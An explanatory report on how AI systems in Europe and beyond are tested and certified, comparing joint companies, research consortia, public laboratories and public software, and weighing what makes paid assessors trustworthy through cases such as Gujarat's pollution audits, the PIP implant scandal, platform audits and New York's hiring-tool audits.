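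VDE's *Artificial intelligence put to test* (2023) lists consulting and training among AIQ's planned services, along with test and training data that AIQ would check for quality and license to companies. AIQ would also develop and rent out simulation environments, for example for self-driving cars. Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, wanted to make "AI made in Hessen" a globally recognised trademark.

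The company is still operating, but on a narrower basis. VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026), which announced a change of leadership on 1 July, describes AIQ's main product as an AI Quality Testing Framework for checking how trustworthy and secure AI models are. The announcement credits AIQ with projects for various partners but mentions no licensed data sets, simulation environments or certificates. AIQ's stated purpose is to help companies improve their AI before problems arise "in production, with customers, or during audits". AIQ therefore mostly does useful consulting work, preparing companies for an assessor.

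Neither announcement gives the amount Hesse has invested. Hesse and VDE are joint shareholders in AIQ, and VDE's deputy chair chairs AIQ's supervisory board. AIQ is a limited company, so an injured person could normally claim only against the company's assets. A customer who trusts an AIQ report because a state government backs it should not assume that the state would pay for a mistake.

Hamburg did something similar with partners already in the assurance business. In July 2022, DEKRA's *Joint Venture* (2022) announced plans for CertifAI, an international certification company, with the audit and consulting firm PwC and a Hamburg innovation fund. DEKRA expected the AI market to grow tenfold by 2028, to 150 billion dollars. According to DEKRA's *Jan Zawadzki to be appointed new CTO at CertifAI*, the partners founded the company at the end of 2022 to test and certify individual AI products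 and components, for example against standards for cars. Competition authorities had cleared the venture by June 2023, according to CMS's *Way cleared for international certification provider for AI* (2023).

In December 2023, CertifAI made the software company LatticeFlow a primary provider of its technical assessments. An arrangement like this can work well, but it involves another company in the assessment. A customer would want to know whether CertifAI's own staff could tell a good LatticeFlow test from a poor one.

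CertifAI's later history is unclear. An undated DEKRA page lists it as a partner "with a specific focus on Germany", a more modest scope than the international company originally planned. There is no readily available record of a closure or merger, or of how many certificates it has issued. CertifAI had also joined a German research consortium, MISSION KI, but VDE no longer named it among the partners when the consortium presented its results in November 2025.

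CertifAI's stated task was to "support, test, and certify" products from development to the finished version. Rules for certification bodies, like those for notified bodies, restrict combining advice with certification, so CertifAI would have had to separate the two by customer or by product.

### Research consortia that write criteria and tools

A government can also pay for criteria and leave the testing to others. Germany did this with MISSION KI, a project led by acatech, the national academy of engineering. The federal government provided €32 million, according to idw, a German science news service. The money also paid for work on data sharing and for AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern. The Kaiserslautern centre advises small companies and founders, with a focus on quality assurance for medical AI, according to DFKI's *Innovation & Quality Center Kaiserslautern*.

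In November 2023, MISSION KI appointed six organisations to develop tests and a voluntary German quality label based on them. acatech's *MISSION KI* names AIQ, CertifAI and a Fraunhofer institute among the six. Two years later, the result was instead a voluntary standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold, which companies can work through on an online portal. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes the standard and names the partners as VDE, AIQ, the Fraunhofer institute, PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to several of Germany's TÜV testing companies.

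The standard has six dimensions, including transparency, non-discrimination and reliability. Like the Fraunhofer catalogue that the emotion recognition study used, it begins with an analysis of how much protection the application needs. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, this analysis selects the values and criteria that matter for that use and sets a target for the test. Software that recommends shoes can therefore skip many of the requirements that a medical tool would have to meet. This saves effort, but it also means that a company can get an easier test by underestimating the need for protection.

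VDE calls the procedure "independently executable", meaning that a company can carry it out on its own, without any independent body. The company then receives a report that shows how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve. This is a first-party assessment, for which the provider alone is responsible. VDE suggests that companies show the report to investors, customers and public buyers, but a buyer should check who completed it.

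VDE offers to evaluate AI systems for a fee, using the standard it helped write (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

France's counterpart was Confiance.ai, a research programme that ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of about €45 million. The institute SystemX led it, and the founding members included the manufacturers Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo and the public research bodies CEA and Inria. The members developed a method for building trustworthy AI, from the first specification to maintenance, and a large collection of software tools, some open source. They tried these on problems from their own factories and products, such as checking welds on car parts from photographs.

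The Confiance.ai programme produced tools for testing AI systems and was never meant to issue certificates. An engineer at Renault could use the tools to test whether a weld checker still works when the lighting changes, and later give the results to an assessor. The programme has ended, and the European Trustworthy AI Association was set up to continue its work. The tools need regular updates to stay useful, because test software that nobody updates soon stops working with new models.

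### A certificate from a public laboratory

LNE, the French testing laboratory that also works in the TEFs, is a public body under the ministry for industry. In July 2021, three years before the EU adopted the AI Act, it began offering voluntary certification of the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. LNE wrote the criteria with a working group that included AI developers, and its own auditors check whether a company meets them.

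LNE's auditors would look at how the entrance camera's provider chooses training photographs, plans its tests, and responds when error rates rise after sale. This audit is closer to engineering than one against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how any organisation manages AI, including one that only uses it. But like a management system certificate, LNE's certificate doesn't show how well this camera works.

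The customer pays for the certificate, sometimes with the TEF discount. LNE offers this discount only to privately owned, profit-making start-ups and smaller companies. When the discount applies, public money helps a private company buy a certificate from a public laboratory. A count of the certificates LNE has issued under the scheme is not readily available.

A publicly owned certifier has no shareholders who might want higher profits, but it still needs customers. LNE charges for its work, competes with private certifiers, and sells training and help with evaluation plans. It is subject to the same rules as CertifAI on separating advice from certification.

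### Public software with industry members

Singapore gave companies software to test their own AI systems. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, released a trial version of this software, called AI Verify, in May 2022. In June 2023 the agency made it open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singaporean company Aicadium joined the agency as leading members, who help set the foundation's direction. Many other companies joined as ordinary members.

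AI Verify is organised around eleven principles. For fairness, robustness and explainability, the software runs technical tests on the model. The rest are assessed mostly through process checks, in which the company answers questions and points to documents. The company runs everything on its own computers and receives a report, so neither the model nor the data has to leave the company. AI Verify sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. The agency is open about this and does not promise that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

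The original software was built for models that sort things into categories or predict numbers. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a separate set of tests for large language models. In 2025 it ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with outside firms that specialise in testing.

For a European provider, AI Verify is a free tool with no legal effect. Testing with it might show that the entrance camera's errors fall mostly on one group of employees, which the provider could record in its technical documentation. The provider would have to do some work first, because a program that searches 2,000 faces for a match is not an ordinary classifier.

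### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who tests | Who pays | Who is liable | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated assessor | Legislators and standards committees | A notified body | The provider | The provider, and the notified body as far as national law allows | The provider and authorities. The public sees the certificate |
| Joint company (AIQ, CertifAI) | Standards bodies or the company | The company or a subcontractor | The owners at first, then customers | The provider, and the company up to its own assets | The customer |
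| Research consortium (MISSION KI, Confiance.ai) | The members | Usually the provider | Mostly the state, sometimes with members | The provider | The provider |
| Public laboratory (LNE) | The laboratory with a working group | The laboratory | The customer, sometimes with an EU discount | The provider, and the laboratory for its own mistakes | The customer, who can show the certificate |
| Public software (AI Verify) | A government agency with industry | The provider or a firm it hires | The state and members for the software, the provider for the tests | The provider | The provider |

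The last column matters most to a buyer. Unless a designated assessor does the assessment, a provider can usually keep a bad result private, and nobody has to tell other assessors about it.

### The entrance camera under two arrangements

Suppose the provider of the entrance camera sells two models in 2028, the original and the version that only checks each face against the employee's badge.

If the harmonised standards are still incomplete, a notified body must assess the original model. BSI, which offers such assessments on its page *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, or its competitor DEKRA could do this if a member state has designated it by then. The provider applies with its documents and test results, which might show that the camera wrongly rejects 1% of employees overall but 6% of those over 60. The notified body can withhold the certificate until the provider has dealt with the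 gap.

If the camera passes the assessment, the provider receives a certificate and can sell the camera throughout the EU, but it has to accept regular audits. The office company knows that an assessor with the power to refuse certification has examined this model.

The badge model is not high-risk, so MISSION KI's standard fits it. The provider starts with the protection needs analysis in the online portal. It would probably rate reliability and non-discrimination as important, because employees depend on the door every morning. The provider then works through the criteria, collects evidence and produces a report, all without an appointment with an assessor.

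If the 6% error rate for older employees turned up here too, an honest report would show a weakness in non-discrimination and point to what the provider could improve. But the provider decides how many older people to test and whether to show the office company the report. It receives a useful list of faults and something to attach to a tender, but no certificate or new right to sell, neither of which it needed for the badge model.

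The lighter check is reasonable here because the badge model can do less harm. If the original camera compares each face with 2,000 others and admits one stranger in a thousand, a single comparison gives a false match about once in two million times. A thief with a stolen badge gets only one comparison. But the provider would be wrong to use the MISSION KI report to advertise the original camera, which has a different task and far more chances to make an error.

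### What companies and public bodies gain by working together

Few people know how to both test a neural network and run an audit, and public bodies struggle to match what industry pays them. CertifAI hired its chief technology officer from Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, where he had been head of AI, and a ministry would have found it difficult to do the same. A joint company can also have such people work for many customers, including small ones that could not employ them themselves.

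When the specialists all work on a standard together, fewer are left to give a second opinion on it. MISSION KI brought together VDE, PwC, Fraunhofer and the TÜV companies, which are many of the organisations a German buyer would otherwise ask to judge the standard. These organisations still compete for customers, so they have reason to point out mistakes in each other's assessments, but probably less reason to criticise criteria they wrote together.

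Sharing equipment and data has a clearer benefit. Suppose recording 3,000 strangers at a door costs €300,000. Most small providers can't afford that, but if twenty of them shared the recordings, each would pay €15,000. Whoever holds the recordings has to keep them secret from providers, and a public laboratory or a joint company is well placed to do that because it doesn't sell cameras. AIQ's early plan for test data was good, but unfortunately little has been heard of it since.

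Public-private partnerships have a mixed record on speed. MISSION KI published its standard about two years after it appointed the consortium, while the first of the AI Act's standards took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to legal effect. But MISSION KI had an easier job, since its standard covers low-risk systems, has no legal effect, and did not need the agreement of national standards bodies across Europe. AIQ was founded 19 months after it was announced. A partnership has to agree on owners, budgets and tasks before it can test anything, and CertifAI's owners also had to wait for the competition authorities.

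The best reason to work together may be to develop common methods. If every assessor measures errors in its own way, a buyer can't compare two cameras even if both are certified. Adra's *CoordinaTEF* page gives a related reason for coordinating the four TEFs, to solve shared problems once and save the cost of duplicated work. MISSION KI also wants public buyers to be able to compare products by uniform criteria. But that would require companies to run the same tests as well as answer the same questions, which a procedure that each provider carries out alone cannot ensure.

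### Industry influence on the criteria

Companies can pull criteria in opposite directions, because AI makers benefit from requirements their products already meet, while assessors benefit from requirements complicated enough that customers need their help. A working group that includes both may settle on a long list of criteria that are costly to document and that products rarely fail. The checklist by Buscemi and colleagues has far more controls than tests, which shows how easily a list can grow in that direction even when researchers draw it up.

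In MISSION KI, PwC, VDE and the TÜV companies have an interest in the standard because they all sell services that become more valuable if customers ask for it. VDE was advertising evaluations within three months of the standard's publication. In Confiance.ai, the manufacturers chose problems from their own businesses, and the resulting tools are strong on tasks like visual inspection but less useful for checking whether a credit score is fair to women. People who are refused entry or a loan by an AI system had little part in writing the criteria. None of this proves that the criteria are too weak or too complicated.

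The same concern applies to the standards behind the AI Act, which have much greater legal weight. In early 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the members of the joint committee writing these standards came from companies or consultancies.

Companies have a good case for helping to write certification criteria. Most people who have tested face recognition in a real building work for a company that makes, buys or assesses it, and criteria written without them could demand tests that nobody can carry out. Industry also does not always ask for lenient rules. For example, the FIDO Alliance's limits for biometric components are much more precise than anything in the AI Act.

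FIDO's members, however, suffer when a weak fingerprint reader lets thieves into bank accounts, so they have their own reasons to be strict. An employer loses less when its hiring tool rejects a good applicant. Industry can therefore be trusted more to set criteria for errors that lose it money. Where other people bear the harm, a public body should at least set the limits itself, much as Levy and Perl propose, and let companies work out how to measure them. It should also pay for outsiders to take part, because a trade union or patients' group can rarely spare someone for three years of committee meetings.

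### Public money and competing labels

PwC and DEKRA are large companies that could pay for their own start-up, so Hamburg's decision to invest public money in CertifAI is open to question. The owners would share any profits, but the city would share any loss. The usual argument for public investment is that private investors hold back while the law doesn't require certificates, and that a city gains jobs and expertise. This was plausible in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, but it is weaker now that DEKRA and BSI have gone through accreditation for biometric systems under their own names.

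MISSION KI and AI Verify have a better claim to public money because anyone can use the results. A small company in Poland can apply the German MISSION KI standard without hiring any of its authors. The benefit is smaller if the public funds the criteria and then has to pay the same organisations to interpret them, so the published version needs to be clear enough to use without help.

Governments also add to the number of labels when they promote their own schemes. In September 2026, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) presented certification by TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz. Two months later, the German TÜV companies presented their first joint AI certification programme, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The programme is due to start in 2027 with three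 kinds of assessment, according to technology journalist René Hesse's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (2026). The pilot customers were a software company, a care project and the Baden-Württemberg police.

An office company in Munich might therefore receive three offers for an entrance camera, one with a TRUSTIFAI certificate, one with a TÜV certificate and one with a MISSION KI report. All three documents are about trustworthy AI, but the certificates are based on an independent assessment, while the provider may have written the report itself. None of them replaces the certificate from a notified body that the camera may need by law. A buyer who doesn't know this could easily base the choice on how the logos look.

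Defenders of competing labels argue that nobody yet knows the best way to assess AI, and that a single official label would lock in today's methods. Their argument is reasonable as long as buyers can find out which schemes detect faults. For that, each scheme would have to publish its criteria, how many applications it received and how many it rejected. Public bodies that own or fund a scheme could make publication a condition of their funding. Without these figures, a provider that fails under one label can try another, and the most lenient scheme may well attract the most customers.

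## Can an assessor paid by the company it assesses be trusted?

An assessor is easier to trust if the company it assesses cannot choose it and if someone else rechecks its work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in India that introduced both safeguards, along with fixed fees and bonuses for accuracy. False reports fell by about 80%. The AI Act mostly lets the provider choose and pay its assessor, and relies on rules of conduct and supervision to keep the assessor honest.

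However, payment by the assessed company is only one possible cause of a bad audit. Announced visits, vague criteria and weak enforcement probably mattered more in the European scandal over PIP breast implants and in two recent audit regimes for algorithms.

### How the conflict of interest works

Suppose a notified body earns €60,000 a year from the provider of the entrance camera. Its tests of a new model show that the camera wrongly rejects 6% of employees over 60. The notified body can demand improvements, which would delay the launch by months, or accept the provider's argument that few people over 60 will use the door. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider can choose any notified body, so a strict assessor may lose the work of assessing the next model to a competitor. It may also lose other work from the same customer, since large certification companies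 also test their customers' products for risks such as electrical faults.

This can affect the result even if nobody offers a bribe. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The assessor may sincerely come to believe that 6% is acceptable.

An assessor also has reasons to be strict, because it could lose its reputation or its designation. Let *G* be what it gains by keeping the customer, *L* what it loses if somebody discovers that it was too lenient, and *p* the probability of discovery. Leniency pays if

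*p* × *L* < *G*

If discovery would cost the notified body €2 million in lost business, leniency is profitable as long as *p*, the chance of discovery, is below 60,000/2,000,000, or 3%. An authority could therefore deter leniency by rechecking one certificate in five, provided that the recheck reliably found the fault, but rechecking one in a hundred would not be enough.

Legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with providers, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note. (They work for the German Accreditation Body, which is itself part of the system that checks assessors.)

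### What the AI Act does about it

The rules on the European Commission's *Article 31* page require a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the AI system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use assessed systems it needs for its own operations. They may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The body must also have procedures to safeguard impartiality and enough in-house experts to judge any subcontracted work.

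These rules prevent an assessor from owning a share of the camera's provider or helping to build the camera, but they don't treat the fee as a threat to independence. Since 2008, the EU's general template for product laws has included a rule against tying the pay of assessors and their managers to the number or results of assessments. Article 31 omits that rule and sets no limit on how many years a notified body can keep the same customer.

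However, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 34 Operational Obligations of Notified Bodies*, a law firm's copy of the text, includes a duty for notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens for providers. This duty is reasonable, especially when the provider is a small firm, but providers can also use it to argue against every additional test.

The national authority that designates a notified body also monitors it. Under *Article 36*, the authority must investigate if it has sufficient reason to believe that the body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties. If it finds a failure, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificates the body should not have issued. The European Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails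 to act.

Withdrawing a notified body's designation is a severe penalty, but it also affects providers that did nothing wrong. Their certificates remain valid for nine months only if a national authority confirms that the AI systems pose no risk and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for them. The new body must finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. If only two notified bodies in Europe can assess remote biometric identification, an authority might well hesitate to close one, because the other would be left with all of its customers.

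The authority also needs a reason to start investigating. Article 36 doesn't require it to retest a sample of certified systems, so a lenient decision about the camera could go unnoticed until employees complain.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had similar safeguards on paper. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could revoke their licences for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

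The system nevertheless worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently took no complete measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of these factories for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

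- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

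Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at factories under the old rules. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The 29-percentage-point difference was due to false reports of compliance. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

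Under the new rules, the share of false reports fell from 29% to about 5%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, so the fall was not simply a result of honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The same firm reported more violations at factories it was assigned to than at factories that had hired it, which is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character.

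The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and almost all of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the board punishes violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so honest reports changed behaviour mainly at factories that had reason to fear these penalties.

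The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because every selected factory got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody rechecked them. Rechecks would be a weak deterrent if factories could still reward lenient auditors with new contracts. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. There is some separate evidence that the bonuses had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose sharply when the bonuses began.

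The researchers estimate the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes how Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the board can choose who audits whom, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL reports that air and water pollution fell by 28% during the experiment, although the published study found no clear fall in air pollution.

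### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

PIP, a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. To save money, it filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body from the late 1990s.

TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality management system and examined the design documents for the implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. According to the facts the EU's Court of Justice later set out, TÜV Rheinland neither looked at PIP's business records nor had any implants tested during those years. The delivery notes and invoices might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for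 the number of implants it sold. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and French courts later sent PIP's founder to prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that EU law did not give notified bodies a general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had no such evidence.

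In 2020, however, the same German court held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by a large group of women. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too.

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but there is no proof that the inspectors were lenient to keep a customer. The more obvious failure is that they examined documents and a factory prepared for their visit while the faulty implants went out to hospitals. They could have asked for more access. Even if someone other than PIP had paid them, inspectors who announced each visit and tested no implants would still have missed the silicone.

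The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices rightly requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act is weaker on this point because the periodic audits under Annex VII don't have to include unannounced visits or repeat tests.

The same fraud would be easy with software. The camera's provider could give the notified body a carefully trained version and sell a cheaper one that runs on a slower chip. To catch this, the notified body could store a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, then buy a camera from an ordinary dealer and check whether its software has the same fingerprint.

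Jacobs and colleagues found that many EU product laws allow certification without later audits of the manufacturer's quality management. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act partly closes this gap by extending Annex VII's rules on follow-up audits to high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its legal duties, such as acting on reports of illegal content and assessing the risks its recommendation algorithms create for children or elections.

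Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, these audits are also part of the first step in assessing AI systems built into very large platforms, along with the platforms' own risk assessments.

Platforms choose their own auditors, but the rules on those auditors are stricter than Article 31 in some ways. A platform can't make the fee depend on the result or keep the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit.

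Most platforms chose one of the four big accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Exceptions included X, which chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia, which chose the London company Holistic AI. In the first reports, which appeared from November 2024, auditors found that platforms met most of the obligations assessed but violated others. A single percentage for all platforms would mean little, because auditors divided the law into requirements in different ways. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on matters that the European Commission was already investigating.

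The overall verdict can also be misleading. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that meets 39 of 40 obligations gets the same overall result as one that meets none. Readers have to look at the individual conclusions to tell the two apart.

Auditors point to the law's vague wording. It requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, for example, but doesn't specify how quickly they must respond or how many errors they may make. EU rules require the platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and auditors have often relied on them. If a platform aims to answer complaints within a week, the auditor may check whether it does so without asking whether a week is too long. Risk assessments are even harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that a platform has written one and consulted experts, but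 there is no agreed method for measuring how much an algorithm harms an election.

Critics worry more about the market for audits. Before the law was adopted, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the few* that platforms could capture their auditors. There are only about two dozen such platforms, and several belong to the same companies. An accounting firm that loses Google or Meta as a customer loses several audits at once, and perhaps unrelated consulting work, which the 12-month rule doesn't cover.

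This dependence plausibly makes auditors more lenient, but the reports aren't proof of that, because vague criteria would produce much the same result. An auditor from a public agency would also have to decide what "timely" means. Defining the criteria should therefore come first, and would also make lenient auditors easier to identify.

Publication is a strength of this regime. Platforms must publish the audit reports, with some confidential parts removed, and explain what they will do about the recommendations. Researchers can compare the reports with what they observe on the platforms, which is impossible for the assessment reports under the AI Act. The Commission also runs its own investigations. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue check marks misled users, but that investigation took two years.

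### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has allowed employers to use some automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but one of those two normally pays for the audit.

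The auditor's central calculation is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the most selected group. If the tool recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

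For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, since it applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers make this decision themselves and don't have to explain it to anyone. An employer with an unflattering audit could therefore decide, on legal advice, that the law doesn't cover its tool, and leave the audit unpublished.

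For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime. The law left key terms unclear, including what makes an auditor independent, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, and three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

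Applicants rarely know that a program ranked them, especially if the employer hasn't posted the notice, so it is not surprising that few complained.

Most of the employers in the study had published no audit that payment could have biased, so payment can't explain this failure. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't have prevented it. In Gujarat, about 30% of the factories submitted no report in a given year, and the new rules did not noticeably change that. New York needed a clear definition of the tools covered and a department that looked for violations without waiting for complaints.

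### Which remedy addresses which cause

| Cause | Remedy | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the assessor and can replace it | A public body assigns the assessor and sets the fee | Gujarat, possibly the large platforms |
| Nobody checks the assessor's work | Random rechecks, with a penalty for poor work | Gujarat, PIP |
| The assessor sees only what the company prepares | Unannounced visits and tests of products bought from dealers | PIP |
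| The criteria are vague | A public body defines the measures and limits | The large platforms, New York |
| Companies skip the audit or ignore the result | An authority searches for violations and imposes fines | New York |

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show how some of these causes can reinforce each other. In the model, a vendor decides how open its AI system is to inspection and how much it spends on reducing harm. Its customer decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can punish the vendor only if there is evidence. If switching to another vendor is expensive, the customer gains little from discovering a fault, so it monitors less. The regulator then gets less evidence, and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm. The vendor still produces the documents that customers require, because it couldn't sell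 the system without them.

In the worked example, which uses invented inputs, the probability of harm starts at 60%. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it only to 37%. Low switching costs bring it down to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. Audits this strong would eliminate the harm even with high switching costs.

The model supports the view that evidence should come from someone the vendor doesn't control, but it assumes that independent audits work, so it can't show how to keep an auditor independent when the vendor pays. Another of its remedies, making vendors pay for the harm their systems cause, gives them a reason to reduce that harm even when audits are poor. This works less well for a biased hiring tool than for a door that stays locked in a fire, because the hiring tool's harm is harder to notice.

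### Would the Gujarat reform work for AI?

But pollution is much easier to measure. The law sets a limit for dust from a chimney, and two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings. Two competent assessors could honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment for the entrance camera is adequate, so a bonus for agreeing with the second assessor might lead the first to guess what the second will think.

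This is a good objection to using the whole package for every part of an AI assessment, but it is much weaker for error rates. If the notified body reports that the camera wrongly rejected 1% of employees in a test, a second laboratory can run the same software on the same recordings and should get the same number. In this respect software is easier to recheck than a chimney, whose emissions change from day to day. The second laboratory would need access to the software and the recordings, and would also have to test the camera on new faces in case the provider had tuned it to the ones in the recordings.

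Gujarat had dozens of audit firms competing on price, while Europe will probably have only a few notified bodies for biometrics. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in more concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without oversight. Random assignment can still work with only two notified bodies, since neither could win customers by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client, which would suit AI systems. A notified body could, for example, assess the camera's provider for one four-year certificate before another body takes over.

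The 80% reduction shouldn't be expected in Europe. It was measured in a market where many auditors charged less than an honest audit cost, and there is no comparable measurement of how often European notified bodies approve products they should refuse. If these bodies are already mostly honest, a reform would achieve less. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets.

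Rechecks are a reasonable first step because they are useful even if the conflict of interest turns out to be small. An authority could have a public laboratory retest one in five certified biometric systems, publish how often the results differed, and restrict the designation of assessors that were repeatedly too lenient. Providers could help fund the retests by paying a fixed contribution with each application. If the rechecks found few faults, there would be little reason for further measures.

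Assigning assessors would probably require changing Article 43, but the AI Act already makes exceptions to providers' free choice of assessor. In one, the Commission entrusts the assessment of systems under the AI Office's supervision to a notified body. The EU could extend this exception to all biometric systems and compare the results with those of assessors that providers chose themselves. This would be easiest before the rules start to apply in December 2027, because few assessors yet have customers they are afraid to lose.

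## How much must an auditor be allowed to see?

An auditor needs to see enough to check the claims in the audit report. The auditor can count an AI system's errors in a test by sending it inputs and reading its answers. To confirm that the provider still uses the tested model, or that the model has no hidden purpose, the auditor usually has to look inside the model or the company. EU law gives assessors of high-risk systems this deeper access mainly as a last resort. Two large AI laboratories have recently let outside evaluators see more, but the laboratories still have a say in what the evaluators publish.

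### Five levels of access

Suppose an auditor has to check a program that ranks job applicants. The provider might offer only documents, such as its risk assessment and test results. The auditor can use these to judge whether the provider planned its work sensibly and whether its records contradict each other, but learns only what somebody chose to write down. The amount of documentation varies a lot. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

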